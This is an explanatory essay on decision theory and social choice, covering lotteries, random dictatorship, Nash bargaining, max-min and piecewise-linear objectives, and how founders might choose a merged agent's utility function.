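Economists call a lottery ex post efficient if every possible outcome is Pareto-optimal. It is ex ante efficient if, judged before the draw, no other lottery is better for one agent and worse for none. Random serial dictatorship is always ex post efficient but may not be ex ante efficient. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, credit this observation to a 1990 paper by Zhou and give an example with five agents and four outcomes. Each agent gets utility 1 from an outcome it approves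 of and 0 from any other.

| Agent | Outcomes it approves of |
|---|---|
| 1 | W, Y |
| 2 | X, Z |
| 3 | W, Z |
| 4 | W |
| 5 | X, Y |

Y is Pareto-optimal because no other outcome pleases both agent 1 and agent 5. Z is Pareto-optimal because no other outcome pleases both agent 2 and agent 3. But a fair coin flip between Y and Z gives agent 4 an expected utility of 0 and everyone else 0.5, while a fair coin flip between W and X gives all five agents 0.5.

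Weights show why mixing Y and Z is wasteful. Exactly one of W and X pleases each agent. The same is true of Y and Z, except that neither pleases agent 4. Under any weights, the combined score of W and X therefore exceeds that of Y and Z by agent 4's weight. If that weight is positive, Y and Z cannot both have the maximum score, so they do not share a flat part.

Random serial dictatorship still gives both Y and Z a positive probability. One time in twenty, agent 2 goes first and narrows the choice to X and Z, then agent 3 goes second and picks Z. Just as often, agent 1 goes first and agent 5 second, which leads to Y. Shifting these probabilities to W and X would give agent 4 an extra 5% chance of an outcome it approves of, without making any other agent worse off.

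Echenique and colleagues assume that the planner knows only how agents rank the outcomes. For that setting, Carroll proved in 2010 that a lottery is ex ante efficient exactly when some utility functions fit the agents' rankings and give every outcome in the lottery the highest total. This resembles the flat-part condition but is more lenient, because any utility functions that fit the rankings will do. Agents who rank *a*, *b* and *c* as A and B do might value the compromise *b* at only 0.5. All three outcomes would then have a total of 1, so the even draw between *a* and *c* passes the test for rankings. The same draw is wasteful for our A and B because they value *b* at 0.7. Founders who want to avoid such waste have to know one another's utilities, not just their rankings.

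That information is difficult to obtain, which gives random dictatorship an advantage. Suppose a merged agent gives A a weight of 0.6 and relies on the utilities the founders report. If both are honest, it chooses *b*. If A claims to value *b* at only 0.1, the scores become 0.6 for *a*, 0.34 for *b* and 0.4 for *c*, so the merged agent chooses *a*, A's favourite outcome. Under random dictatorship, a founder's report matters only if that founder is selected, so lying gains it nothing.

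Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, cite Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem that when no agent is indifferent between any two outcomes, random dictatorships are the only ex post efficient rules under which nobody can gain by lying. In 1980, Hylland proved a version for agents who report utility functions, as Börgers and Smith (2014) explain in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*. This version assumes that there are at least three outcomes, and that the rule always picks an outcome that everyone likes best and never picks one that everyone likes least.

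Börgers and Smith propose a rule that gives up this complete protection against strategic behaviour. It lets the agents replace the random draw with a compromise if they all agree. A and B could agree on *b*, for example, and raise their expected utilities from 0.5 to 0.7. When each agent knows its own utility function but not the others', no agent has lower expected utility under this rule than under random dictatorship, whatever the agents believe about one another, and sometimes an agent does better.

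The agents may still regret the compromise once they learn everyone's utility function. Suppose both want *a*, but each expects the other to want *c*. So both accept *b*, although random dictatorship would have given them *a* for certain. Börgers and Smith prove that, judged with all utility functions known, any rule other than random dictatorship sometimes leaves an agent worse off than random dictatorship would.

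### Why the draw must bind

Suppose the founders agree on the even draw between *a* and *b*. If the coin selects *a*, B gets 0 and wants another toss, which would raise its expected utility to 0.35. A refuses because another toss would lower its own expected utility from 1 to 0.85. If the coin selects *b*, A wants another toss and B refuses. Both results are Pareto-optimal, so no new agreement can help one founder without hurting the other. But if the loser can take its resources back after an unlucky toss, the other founder has no reason to accept the gamble.

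Drawing the utility function before the merged agent starts work helps to prevent a later redraw. An agent that maximises 0.8 × u_A + 0.2 × u_B scores *a* at 0.8 and a redraw at 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75, so it has a reason to refuse the redraw. An agent with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 scores both at 0.7, so it has no reason to refuse. *A fungibility theorem* similarly assumes that a person who draws a policy for life at random will keep to it.

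Philosophers also debate whether a redraw would be fair. John Broome holds that lottery winners have a justified complaint if a later lottery ignores their win, but Gerard Vong disagrees. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* defends Broome, arguing that winners can have a legitimate reason to complain even when other reasons outweigh it and they stay silent.

### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a random draw can be valuable for its fairness alone. In his example, as described by Epstein and Segal (1992) in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, a government must give an indivisible good to one of two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A, for utilities of (1, 0), or toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the government maximises expected utility and is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must also be indifferent between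 either one and the toss, because the value of the toss is the average of two equal numbers. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake".

Pareto optimality does not settle this, because every lottery between the two people is Pareto-optimal. The objection is to Harsanyi's premise that the group's own preferences satisfy independence. Epstein and Segal mention the court case of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, to treat people with equal rights equally and to guard against partiality.

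Epstein and Segal replace independence with two weaker conditions on the group's preferences. Suppose the group is indifferent between lotteries X and Y.

- *Mixture symmetry*: the group is also indifferent between a one-third chance of X (with Y otherwise) and a two-thirds chance of X, and likewise for any other pair of mirrored odds.
- *Randomisation preference*: if one member prefers X and another prefers Y, the group prefers a fair coin toss between X and Y to either one.

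They keep Strong Pareto and continuity, and assume that each member maximises expected utility. They then prove that the group maximises a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities, which increases with each of them. If the function treats two people alike, it can take the form

W = λ × (u_A² + u_B²) + 2 × u_A × u_B,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. As λ approaches 1, W approaches (u_A + u_B)², which ranks options just as the ordinary sum does. With λ = 0.5, a lottery that gives A the good with probability q scores 0.5 + q × (1 − q). Giving the good to A outright scores 0.5 and a fair toss scores 0.75. Mirrored odds such as 0.3 and 0.7 have equal scores.

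This function does not always favour coin tosses. In the running example, the toss between *a* and *c* again scores 0.75, but *b* scores 1.47. The formula needs a common scale for the members' utilities, like any sum that treats the members alike, and it also needs a common zero.

A natural objection is that such a government would never stop tossing coins, because once the coin has selected A, giving A the good seems to score 0.5 and tossing again seems to score 0.75. Epstein and Segal reply that the government should count the chances people have already had. If it honours the result, each person had a half chance overall, which scores 0.75. If it tosses again whenever A wins, A's overall chance falls to a quarter, which scores 0.6875.

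In their second example, two people share an indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3 in total. A planner that maximises the product of expected utilities tosses a coin for the health and gives each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 7. Suppose person 1 wins the toss. If the planner then maximises the product again, it gives both units of money to person 2, because 10 × 3 is greater than 12 × 2. Under that policy, each person's expected utility before the toss is only 6.5.

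To keep to the original plan, the planner must add to each person's utility the utility they would have had if the coin had landed the other way, and maximise (u_1 + 2) × (u_2 + 12). Giving each person one unit of money then scores 14 × 14 = 196, and giving everything to person 2 scores 12 × 15 = 180. A merged agent with a quadratic objective therefore has to remember past draws. Founders can avoid this by tossing the coin themselves and then building an agent that maximises a weighted sum, though that agent will see no advantage in tossing coins to decide who gets goods that turn up later.

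Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that chance already distributes advantages through birth and life history, and asked why an official lottery should be fairer than nature's. Epstein and Segal answer that their condition calls for a coin toss only when the group is still indifferent between the options. If the group counts nature's lottery as a fair draw, it doesn't need to hold another. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't specify when the group should start counting draws, so we can't determine from the theory alone whether a particular person has already had a fair chance.

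Equal chances can also conflict with equal results. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato discuss an example from Adler and Sanchirico with two options. The first gives A 3 units and B 1 unit for certain. The second is a fair coin toss that gives 4 units to one person and nothing to the other. The toss gives each person an expected 2 units, but it always leaves them 4 units apart, compared with 2 under the certain option.

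### Outcomes that include the coin toss

Mongin and Pivato also describe an example from Mark Machina, in which a mother has one present for two children and prefers to let a random draw decide who gets it. She seems to violate expected utility theory because she values the draw more than giving the present to either child. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, points out that such examples usually assume that utility depends only on material goods. If "the daughter gets the present after a fair draw" and "the daughter gets it because her mother chose her" are different outcomes, the mother can prefer the first and still maximise expected utility. *Counterfactual desirability* develops a decision theory in which the value of what happens can depend on what might have happened, and shows that agents with such preferences can still maximise desirability.

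On this reply the mother is rational, but it creates a problem for the claim that merged agents have a convex feasible utility set. That claim relies on a lottery between two choices producing the same outcomes as the choices themselves, with the same utilities. If an outcome includes the way it came about, a coin toss between "A gets the good by decree" and "B gets the good by decree" produces neither outcome, because the coin decides who gets the good.

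Suppose A and B each gain an extra 0.1 utility if their overall chances of getting Diamond's indivisible good are exactly equal. A fair toss is then worth (0.6, 0.6), and a lottery that gives A the good with any other probability q is worth (q, 1 − q). The set of achievable utility pairs is not convex, because it lacks the point (0.8, 0.3), halfway between the fair toss and giving the good to A outright. If the founders toss a coin to choose between those two options, A has a 75% chance of the good overall, which is worth (0.75, 0.25).

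That lottery is Pareto-optimal, because the fair toss is worse for A and any other odds are worse for one of the agents. But it does not maximise any weighted sum. With weights w and 1 − w, it scores 0.25 + 0.5w. Giving the good to A scores w, and the fair toss scores 0.6. The lottery matches the first only if w is at most 0.5 and the second only if w is at least 0.7, so no w can do both. The separating-line argument therefore fails, and so does the mixture theorem that relies on it.

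In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley prove that the linearity of utility follows from the Principal Principle, which requires agents to match their degrees of belief to known chances, and a thesis they call Chance Neutrality. According to Chance Neutrality, once we take it as given that something happens, it doesn't matter how likely it was. Someone who values a fair chance for its own sake rejects this thesis, so they cannot justify linearity this way. Founders can keep the mixture theorem if their utility functions cover only results and they treat fairness as a reason to choose particular odds. If they want fairness in the utility functions themselves, they have to compare whole procedures and cannot assume that the feasible set is convex.

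### Mixed policies in reinforcement learning

Random mixtures also appear in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act over many steps and receives a separate reward for each objective or user. A policy tells the program what to do in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy may choose at random. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine the objectives in such problems.

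Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single neural network to produce policies for many different sets of weights. Their measure of fairness ranks the users' expected rewards and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With two users and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a policy with expected rewards of (1, 0) scores 1/3, while choosing with equal probability between that policy and one with expected rewards of (0, 1) scores 1/2. They show that stochastic policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, and in experiments across three domains their methods found fairer solutions than existing methods did. Because the measure uses expected rewards, this is fairness in Diamond's sense, and users with equal expected rewards may still receive unequal rewards in a particular run.

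Randomising does not always help. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), which studies trade-offs between a decision-maker's performance and fairness, proves that stochastic policies add new Pareto-optimal points only if the frontier of deterministic policies curves inward somewhere, for example in a dent that mixtures can fill.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the whole frontier for programs that run indefinitely and have several average costs to minimize. With finitely many states and actions, and under a standard assumption about how the program moves between states, the achievable costs form a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Each corner comes from a deterministic policy. With K objectives, each point on the frontier can be reached by mixing at most K Pareto-optimal deterministic policies,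 for the same geometric reason that n corners suffice for n agents.

Neighbouring corners correspond to policies that differ in only one state, so the program can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. The right probability depends on how often each policy visits the state. Suppose policy 1 spends 20% of its time there and policy 2 spends 60%, and we want average costs halfway between theirs. The program should then follow policy 1 in that state with probability

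(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

Luo and Pappas apply their results to a sensor with limited energy that must decide when to send its estimates over an unreliable channel. Each corner of the frontier corresponds to a rule under which the sensor transmits when some quantity passes a threshold, and the sensor reaches the points in between by randomising between two such rules.

In this setting, every mixture has an equivalent policy that depends only on the current state, not on an initial draw. This isn't guaranteed in every multi-objective problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a sufficient condition for such policies to reach the whole frontier.

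Repeated randomisation also removes the conflict over whether to redraw. If the program draws one of two policies at the start and keeps it forever, one objective does worse than the average permanently. If it randomises each time it returns to the state in question, its long-run average on each objective converges to that of the mixture. Founders who face many similar decisions, and care only about their average utility over time, can therefore be almost certain of getting the compromise instead of relying on a single draw.

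## Nonlinear ways of combining utilities

The founders can give the merged agent a single nonlinear objective whose only maximum lies inside a flat part of the frontier, instead of drawing its utility function at random. A weighted sum cannot have its only maximum there. The merged agent may still randomize. In the running example, (0.85, 0.35) is available only as an even lottery between *a* and *b*, and an agent with a suitable nonlinear objective prefers that lottery to either outcome.

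### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose the agents get utilities d1, …, dn if they fail to agree. Economists call this list the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible point that maximises the product of the agents' gains,

(u1 − d1) × … × (un − dn),

among the points where no agent gets less than its disagreement utility. Without that restriction, an outcome that hurts two agents badly could win, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In Nash's example, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60, which is the most they can achieve.

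The units of the utility functions don't affect the Nash solution, because doubling all of A's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking the same. Changing the disagreement point can change the solution. In the running example, the solution is *b* if both agents get 0 when talks fail. If A would get 0.6 and B would get 0, it is a lottery with a one-third chance of *a* and a two-thirds chance of *b*, which gives utilities of about (0.8, 0.467).

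In the weighted version, each agent has a positive weight g_i, often called its bargaining power, and the weights add up to 1. If we set every disagreement utility to 0, the merged agent maximises

G(u) = u1^g1 × … × un^gn.

This is the weighted geometric mean of the utilities. With equal weights, it is the nth root of Nash's product, so the same options maximize both.

If the feasible set is compact and convex, and some feasible point gives every agent a positive utility, G has exactly one maximum. The logarithm of G is g1 × log u1 + … + gn × log un, and the logarithm of the average of two different positive numbers is higher than the average of their logarithms. So if two points tied for the maximum, G would be higher at their midpoint.

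The table compares the two kinds of mean in the running example.

| Weight on A | Weighted sum selects | Weighted geometric mean selects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | *c* | (0.467, 0.8) |
| 0.5 | *b* | *b* |
| 0.69 | *b* | *b* |
| 0.71 | *a* | (0.71, 0.677) |
| 0.85 | *a* | (0.85, 0.35) |
| 0.95 | *a* | (0.95, 0.117) |

When A's weight rises from 0.69 to 0.71, B loses all its utility under the weighted sum, but only about 0.02 under the geometric mean. If A and B divide one unit of a good, and each agent's utility equals its share, maximizing the geometric mean gives each agent a share equal to its weight. If the good is indivisible, each agent gets it with probability equal to its weight.

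### Weights for a chosen point

Suppose the founders have chosen a Pareto-optimal point p that gives every agent a positive utility. By the separation argument, p maximises a weighted sum with some nonnegative weights f1, …, fn. The following weights make p a maximum of the geometric mean:

g_i = p_i × f_i / (p1 × f1 + … + pn × fn).

So g_i is agent i's share of the weighted sum at p. The sum's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so at p = (0.85, 0.35) its terms are 0.595 and 0.105. These add up to 0.7, which gives g = (0.85, 0.15). With g as the weights, G is 0 at *a*, 0.7 at *b* and about 0.744 at p, whereas the weighted sum is 0.7 at all three.

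The proof of the general claim compares any feasible point u with p through the ratios u_i/p_i. The average of these ratios, with weights g_i, equals the weighted sum at u divided by the weighted sum at p. This is at most 1 because p maximises the weighted sum. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so the geometric mean of the ratios is also at most 1. This geometric mean equals G(u)/G(p), so G(u) ≤ G(p).

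If all the weights are positive, p is the only maximum, because the two means are equal only when all the ratios are equal, and equal ratios with an average of 1 must all be 1. The 2020 version of Che and colleagues' work already uses this formula to calculate bargaining powers.

The curved money example needed a ranked list to single out J = (0.5, 0.5). Since J maximises the sum with equal weights and gives both agents the same utility, the formula gives g = (0.5, 0.5), and Nash's product singles out J in one step. The product is also much less sensitive to errors. Overestimating B's utilities by a tenth of a percent made the ranked list give B everything, but the same error multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor, so Nash's product still selects J.

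### Continuity and weights of zero

Small changes in the weights cause small changes in the outcome, as long as all weights stay positive. Suppose a sequence of weights approaches g, with every weight in g positive. The selected points have at least one limit point, because the feasible set is compact. By continuity, any limit point must maximise the geometric mean with weights g. The maximiser is unique, so the selected points converge to it.

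This fails when several weights approach zero together. Suppose A can receive up to one unit of money, and B and C share another unit. With weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), B and C get half each. With weights (0.98, 0.016, 0.004), B gets 0.8 and C gets 0.2. These divisions stay the same if B's and C's weights shrink towards zero in fixed proportion, so the limit depends on the proportion. At (1, 0, 0), every division of B and C's unit ties, including those that waste money, and no tie-breaking rule can restore continuity.

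The founders can avoid the problem by reserving a small total weight ε and dividing it equally among the agents:

new weight = (1 − ε) × g_i + ε/n.

With ε = 0.03, the weights (1, 0, 0) become (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The outcome then changes continuously with the original weights, but it differs slightly from the outcome those weights would give.

Positive weights also leave some Pareto-optimal points out of reach. If p maximises G, then a small step from p towards any other feasible point u changes the logarithm of G at the rate

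g1 × (u1/p1 − 1) + … + gn × (un/pn − 1).

This can't be positive, so p also maximises the ordinary sum with weights g_i/p_i. On a convex set, therefore, any point that maximises a geometric mean with positive weights also maximises some sum with positive weights. The point (1, 1) in the two-good economy, for example, maximises neither.

The product has another weakness when some agents can't gain at all. *Geometric UDT*, a post about machines uncertain about human values, treats rival hypotheses about those values as bargainers. In its example, humans want either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability. Each hypothesis's utility depends equally on what the machine makes in the world where that hypothesis is true and in the world where the other is true. The expected value is 100 for making only rainbows, 90 for making only puppies, and 95 for making whatever humans want. A machine that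 maximises expected value would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

The post instead maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over a disagreement point, which is what each hypothesis would get from a machine that acts on what it has learned. No hypothesis can end up with less than this. But if two hypotheses assign exactly opposite utilities, neither can gain without the other losing. The product is then zero for every permitted policy, so the rule ranks them all equally, even when a third hypothesis could gain at no one's expense.

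One remedy is to multiply only the gains of the agents who can gain. These gains can all be positive at once, because the average of outcomes that each benefit a different agent is also feasible. A Pareto improvement would have to help at least one of these agents and would therefore raise the product, so the outcome that maximizes the product is Pareto-optimal.

### Sequential Nash bargaining

Ranked lists let weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal point, and Che and colleagues prove a similar result for Nash bargaining done in rounds. They assume that every agent gets utility 0 if the agents disagree, and more than 0 at every Pareto-optimal point. In each round, a group of agents maximises a weighted product of its members' utilities, choosing from the points that survived the previous round. Each group contains all members of the previous one and at least one new agent, and the last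 group contains everyone. A point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it survives every round of some such sequence.

In the two-good economy, A bargains alone in round 1 and keeps only the outcomes where it gets all of the first good. A and B then maximise u_A × u_B, which selects (1, 1).

The proof replaces each utility with its logarithm, which turns products into weighted sums and bargaining rounds into a ranked list. The set of logarithms may not be convex, but adding every point that is worse than an existing point for some agents and better for none makes it convex. The theorem on ranked lists then applies, and the added points do not affect which points are Pareto-optimal.

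The 2020 version shows that separate groups can also reach every Pareto-optimal point, with each agent bargaining in only one round. Weighted sums don't allow this. In the example with the point (1/2, 1/2, −1/2), A and B could agree only to maximise the sum of their utilities, which let C choose an outcome that left A with nothing. If A and B maximise the product instead, they settle on 1/2 each, and C then takes the best remaining outcome, which gives C −1/2. (Adding a constant to C's utility satisfies the assumption about disagreement utilities.) A product fixes the utilities of all agents in the group, so later groups can't redistribute among them.

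### Maximising the smallest ratio

A different kind of objective reaches every Pareto-optimal point in a single step. Let p be the point the founders want, and choose a reference point z that is worse than p for every agent. The merged agent maximises the smallest of the ratios

(u_i − z_i) / (p_i − z_i).

Every ratio is 1 at p, so p scores 1. If some feasible point u scores at least 1, every agent gets at least as much at u as at p. Since p is Pareto-optimal, no agent can get more at u, so u = p. Therefore p is the only maximum.

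This proof does not use convexity or weights, so the rule works for the point (1, 1) in the two-good economy and, with z = (−1, −1), for the point (1, 0) on the quarter disc. In the running example, with z = (0, 0) and p = (0.85, 0.35), *a* scores 0, *b* scores about 0.82 and p scores 1.

The founders only need to know the proportions of their gains, not the exact outcome. The target (17, 7) gives the same ranking as (0.85, 0.35), with all scores divided by 20. The founders can therefore agree on a ratio of 17 to 7 without knowing how much utility is available, and the merged agent then finds the best feasible point. If they had to name the outcome in advance, the rule might seem pointless, since they could order the merged agent to choose it.

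Some choices of proportions can lead the merged agent to pick an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. On the unit square, with a target of (1, 0.5), the merged agent maximises the smaller of u_A and 2 × u_B. The point (1, 0.5) has the highest possible score of 1, but so does (1, 1), which is better for B and no worse for A.

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) gives a rule for breaking such ties. The merged agent first raises the smallest ratio as far as possible. It then identifies the agents who can still gain without pushing anyone below that level, maximises the smallest ratio among them, and repeats this until no one can gain. On the unit square, B can still gain, so the merged agent chooses (1, 1).

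Garrabrant also shows that the Nash solution is a point where a weighted sum and the max-min rule agree, once the utilities are suitably rescaled. Let p maximise a weighted geometric mean with positive weights g_i, and rescale the utilities so that each agent gets exactly 1 at p. By the argument about small steps, the average of the rescaled utilities, with weights g_i, is at most 1 at every feasible point, so p maximises this average. The smallest rescaled utility can't exceed the average, so p also maximises the smallest. For the given weights, p is the only such point where all agents have the same rescaled utility.

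### Choices without lotteries

Nonlinear objectives are especially useful when the agents can't use lotteries, because weighted sums may then fail to select a compromise, as with (2, 2) in abramdemski's example. They also fail to select (0.4, 0.4) when the only other choices are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The product u_A × u_B selects it, since it scores 0.16 and the other two score 0. The max-min rule with equal proportions selects it too.

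If lotteries become available, both rules switch to a coin toss between the extremes, which gives each agent 0.5.

Maximizing the product of utilities can miss a Pareto-optimal compromise. Among the options (1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 1), the middle one is Pareto-optimal, but its product is 0.09 and the other two products are 0.1. Unequal weights don't help, because the middle option's weighted geometric mean is 0.3 for any weights, while the better of the other two has at least √0.1, or about 0.316. The other two also tie when the weights are equal, so the maximum is no longer guaranteed to be unique. The max-min rule with equal proportions still selects (0.3, 0.3).

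### Piecewise-linear objectives

Che and colleagues also look for an objective that is as close to linear as possible but doesn't need several rounds or infinitely small weights. They start with a ranked list that allows a Pareto-optimal point p with positive utilities. They then rescale the sums in the list so that they are all equal at p, and have the merged agent maximise the lowest one.

The list for (1, 1) in the two-good economy has weights (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The two sums are 1 and 2 at that point, so we halve the second one and get

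W = the smaller of u_A and (u_A + u_B)/2.

Only (1, 1) reaches W = 1. u_A can't exceed 1, so it must be exactly 1, and then u_B can't exceed 1 either. In general, a point eliminated by a sum in the ranked list scores lower than p on that sum, so its lowest sum is below the common value at p.

A poorly chosen objective of this kind can have maxima that are not Pareto optimal. On the unit square, the smaller of u_A and u_A + u_B is always u_A, so (1, 0) ties with (1, 1) even though B does worse there. Che and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the last sum, which gives everyone a positive weight, to be the lowest (or tied for lowest) at every maximum. This objective doesn't meet that requirement, because at (1, 1) the last sum is 2 and u_A is 1.

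With this condition, a point with positive utilities is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises an objective of this form. But Che and colleagues know of no natural axioms that characterise these objectives, and a ranking that includes the condition can be incomplete. With the objective from the unit square, for example, such a ranking does not compare (1, 1) with (0, 0), although both agents prefer (1, 1). The construction is better suited to reaching a chosen point than to comparing outcomes in general.

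### Zeros and units

Each kind of objective requires different information about the agents, as Garrabrant points out:

| Objective | Weights | Zero of each utility function | Unit of each utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | needed | not needed | needed |
| Weighted geometric mean | needed | needed | not needed |
| Max-min | not needed | needed | needed |

Garrabrant uses characters from *Sesame Street* to show how the choice of utility units affects a merged agent. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of units from each cookie, an agent that maximises the sum spends nearly everything on cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and even the best outcome gives him only a tiny fraction of a unit. If the others can easily get more than that, a max-min agent spends nearly everything on Oscar. Rescaling either character's utilities does not change which outcome maximises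 the geometric mean.

Changing the zero point of an agent's utility does affect which option the geometric mean selects. In the last example without lotteries, measuring each agent's utility from 0.1 instead of 0 changes the options to (0.9, 0), (0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0.9), and the product now selects the middle option. The geometric mean thus doesn't require comparing the agents' units, but the founders must agree on a baseline for each agent, such as what it would get without a merger.

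### Rejecting independence

These objectives violate the independence axiom. The merged agent that maximises the geometric mean with weights 0.85 and 0.15 prefers *b*, which scores 0.7, to *a*, which scores 0. Mixing each option equally with *b* reverses this preference, because *b* mixed with itself is still *b*, while the mixture of *a* and *b* scores about 0.744.

Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the axiom, using the example of a married couple who must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which Bob would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta otherwise, because the chance of California already gives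 Bob so much.

The product of expected utilities can produce these choices. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The product of Alice's and Bob's utilities is 6 for Boston and 3 for Atlanta, so Boston ranks higher. The ranking reverses when each city is the fallback in a plan with an 80% chance of California. The plan with Atlanta gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 18.04, while the plan with Boston gives them 2 and 8.6, for a product of 17.2. This reversal violates independence because both plans contain the same chance of California.

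The standard objection is that someone could exploit the couple. After the offer fails to arrive, a trader could charge them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, which they would have preferred if California had never been possible. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because they are "updateless", meaning that they carry out the plan that was best before they learned the outcome. Under that plan, Bob has already had a fair chance. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that agents can drop independence without becoming irrational or exploitable.

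The reply works only if the couple stick to the plan. A merged agent that evaluated its options from scratch after each coin toss would never stop tossing, like the government in the objection to Epstein and Segal.

Gustafsson's *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* raises a related problem for views that give priority to people with low expected welfare. These views transform each person's expected welfare to favour the worse off and then add up the results, just as the geometric mean adds up logarithms of expected utilities. They can recommend a sequence of choices that lowers everyone's expected welfare. The planner from the previous section who maximised the product again after tossing a coin for health is an example.

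Critics of the couple example have also suggested ways to keep expected utility. One is for Bob to compensate Alice. A contract in which they move to Boston and Bob pays Alice may be better for both than falling back on Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that if the couple could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and settle the rest through payments, but assumes that adequate compensation is impossible for such a large decision. Another suggestion is to let the couple's joint utility for a city depend on whether Bob received an offer. This restores expected utility, but the joint function must then include the couple's view of what is fair after a lost chance, so it is no longer a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's original utilities.

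For a single decision, the founders can often avoid the dispute. Suppose one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets utility 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. A merged agent could pursue the paperclip goal, with a 0.95 probability of success, or the staple goal, with a 0.94 probability. If it maximises the equally weighted sum of the AIs' expected utilities, it always pursues paperclips, so the staple AI has no reason to join. If it maximises the product of their expected utilities, it chooses the goal by tossing a fair coin, which gives the AIs expected utilities of 0.475 and 0.47.

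The two AIs get the same expected utilities if they toss the coin themselves and then build an agent that pursues only the winner's goal. That agent satisfies independence. A nonlinear objective has a clearer advantage when the AIs can't hold a trustworthy coin toss beforehand, or when they want the merged agent to keep seeking compromises in decisions they haven't foreseen.

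## One optimal outcome and a rule for many choices

A merged agent that will make many decisions needs a rule for choosing from whatever feasible set it faces. Two claims about such rules are easy to confuse:

1. If a rule always selects Pareto-optimal outcomes, each outcome it selects maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities.
2. If a rule always selects Pareto-optimal outcomes, it maximises one fixed weighted sum in every set.

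The first claim is the separating-line theorem applied to one convex set at a time, but the second is false. LessWrong user kilobug explained in a comment on *A fungibility theorem* that the theorem gives separate weights for each situation, whereas an agent with a utility function must use the same weights in all of them.

### Nash bargaining on two days

Suppose A and B share a machine and must divide each day's use of it. B's utility equals its share of the day. On a quiet day A's utility also equals its share, but on a busy day it is twice A's share. Both get 0 if they fail to agree, and they can leave the machine idle. The feasible sets contain the nonnegative utilities with

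u_A + u_B ≤ 1 on a quiet day, and
u_A + 2 × u_B ≤ 2 on a busy day.

The Nash solution, which here maximises u_A × u_B, gives each agent half of either day. The utilities are (1/2, 1/2) on a quiet day and (1, 1/2) on a busy one. Both points are Pareto-optimal, but no fixed weights allow both:

| Weight on B, if A's is 1 | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | all to A | all to A |
| 1 | every full division ties | all to A |
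| between 1 and 2 | all to B | all to A |
| 2 | all to B | every full division ties |
| above 2 | all to B | all to B |

An equal split requires weights of 1 and 1 on a quiet day and 1 and 2 on a busy day. A's utilities double on busy days, but this does not affect how the Nash solution divides the machine, because that solution does not depend on the units of utility. For an agent with fixed weights, the doubling is a reason to give A more time.

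### Weights found after the choice

Wei Dai, another commenter on the post, questioned whether the theorem gives anyone a reason to adopt a weighted sum, using Nash bargaining to compare two ways to build a merged agent. In the first, the founders compute the Pareto frontier, find the Nash solution, read the weights off the frontier's slope at that point, and build an agent that maximises the weighted sum. The agent then searches the same options and arrives at the outcome the founders already had. In the second, the founders give the agent their separate utility functions and the bargaining rule, which it applies directly. Wei Dai saw no reason to prefer the first design, because the founders have made the decision before they know the weights.

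On a quiet day the first design is worse than redundant, because every full division ties under its equal weights.

This is also jessicata's "rationalization" objection to abramdemski's post. jessicata added that the objection applies to Bayesian decision theory too, since someone may have reached an admissible decision rule without using the prior that makes it optimal. abramdemski basically agreed, and asked what alternative to Bayesian decision theory would follow.

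A commenter who replied to Wei Dai accepted that the theorem doesn't tell the founders how to reach an agreement. On this reading, it shows only that once they have agreed on an outcome, they can find weights for an agent that knows nothing else about the negotiation. The commenter's example was a raffle in which two people, whom we can call Vera and Will, jointly buy one ticket for a chance to win an animal. Their expected utilities are as follows:

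| | Vera | Will |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket with a good chance of a koala | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Ticket with a good chance of a lemur | 0.64 | 1.86 |
| No ticket | 0.635 | 1 |

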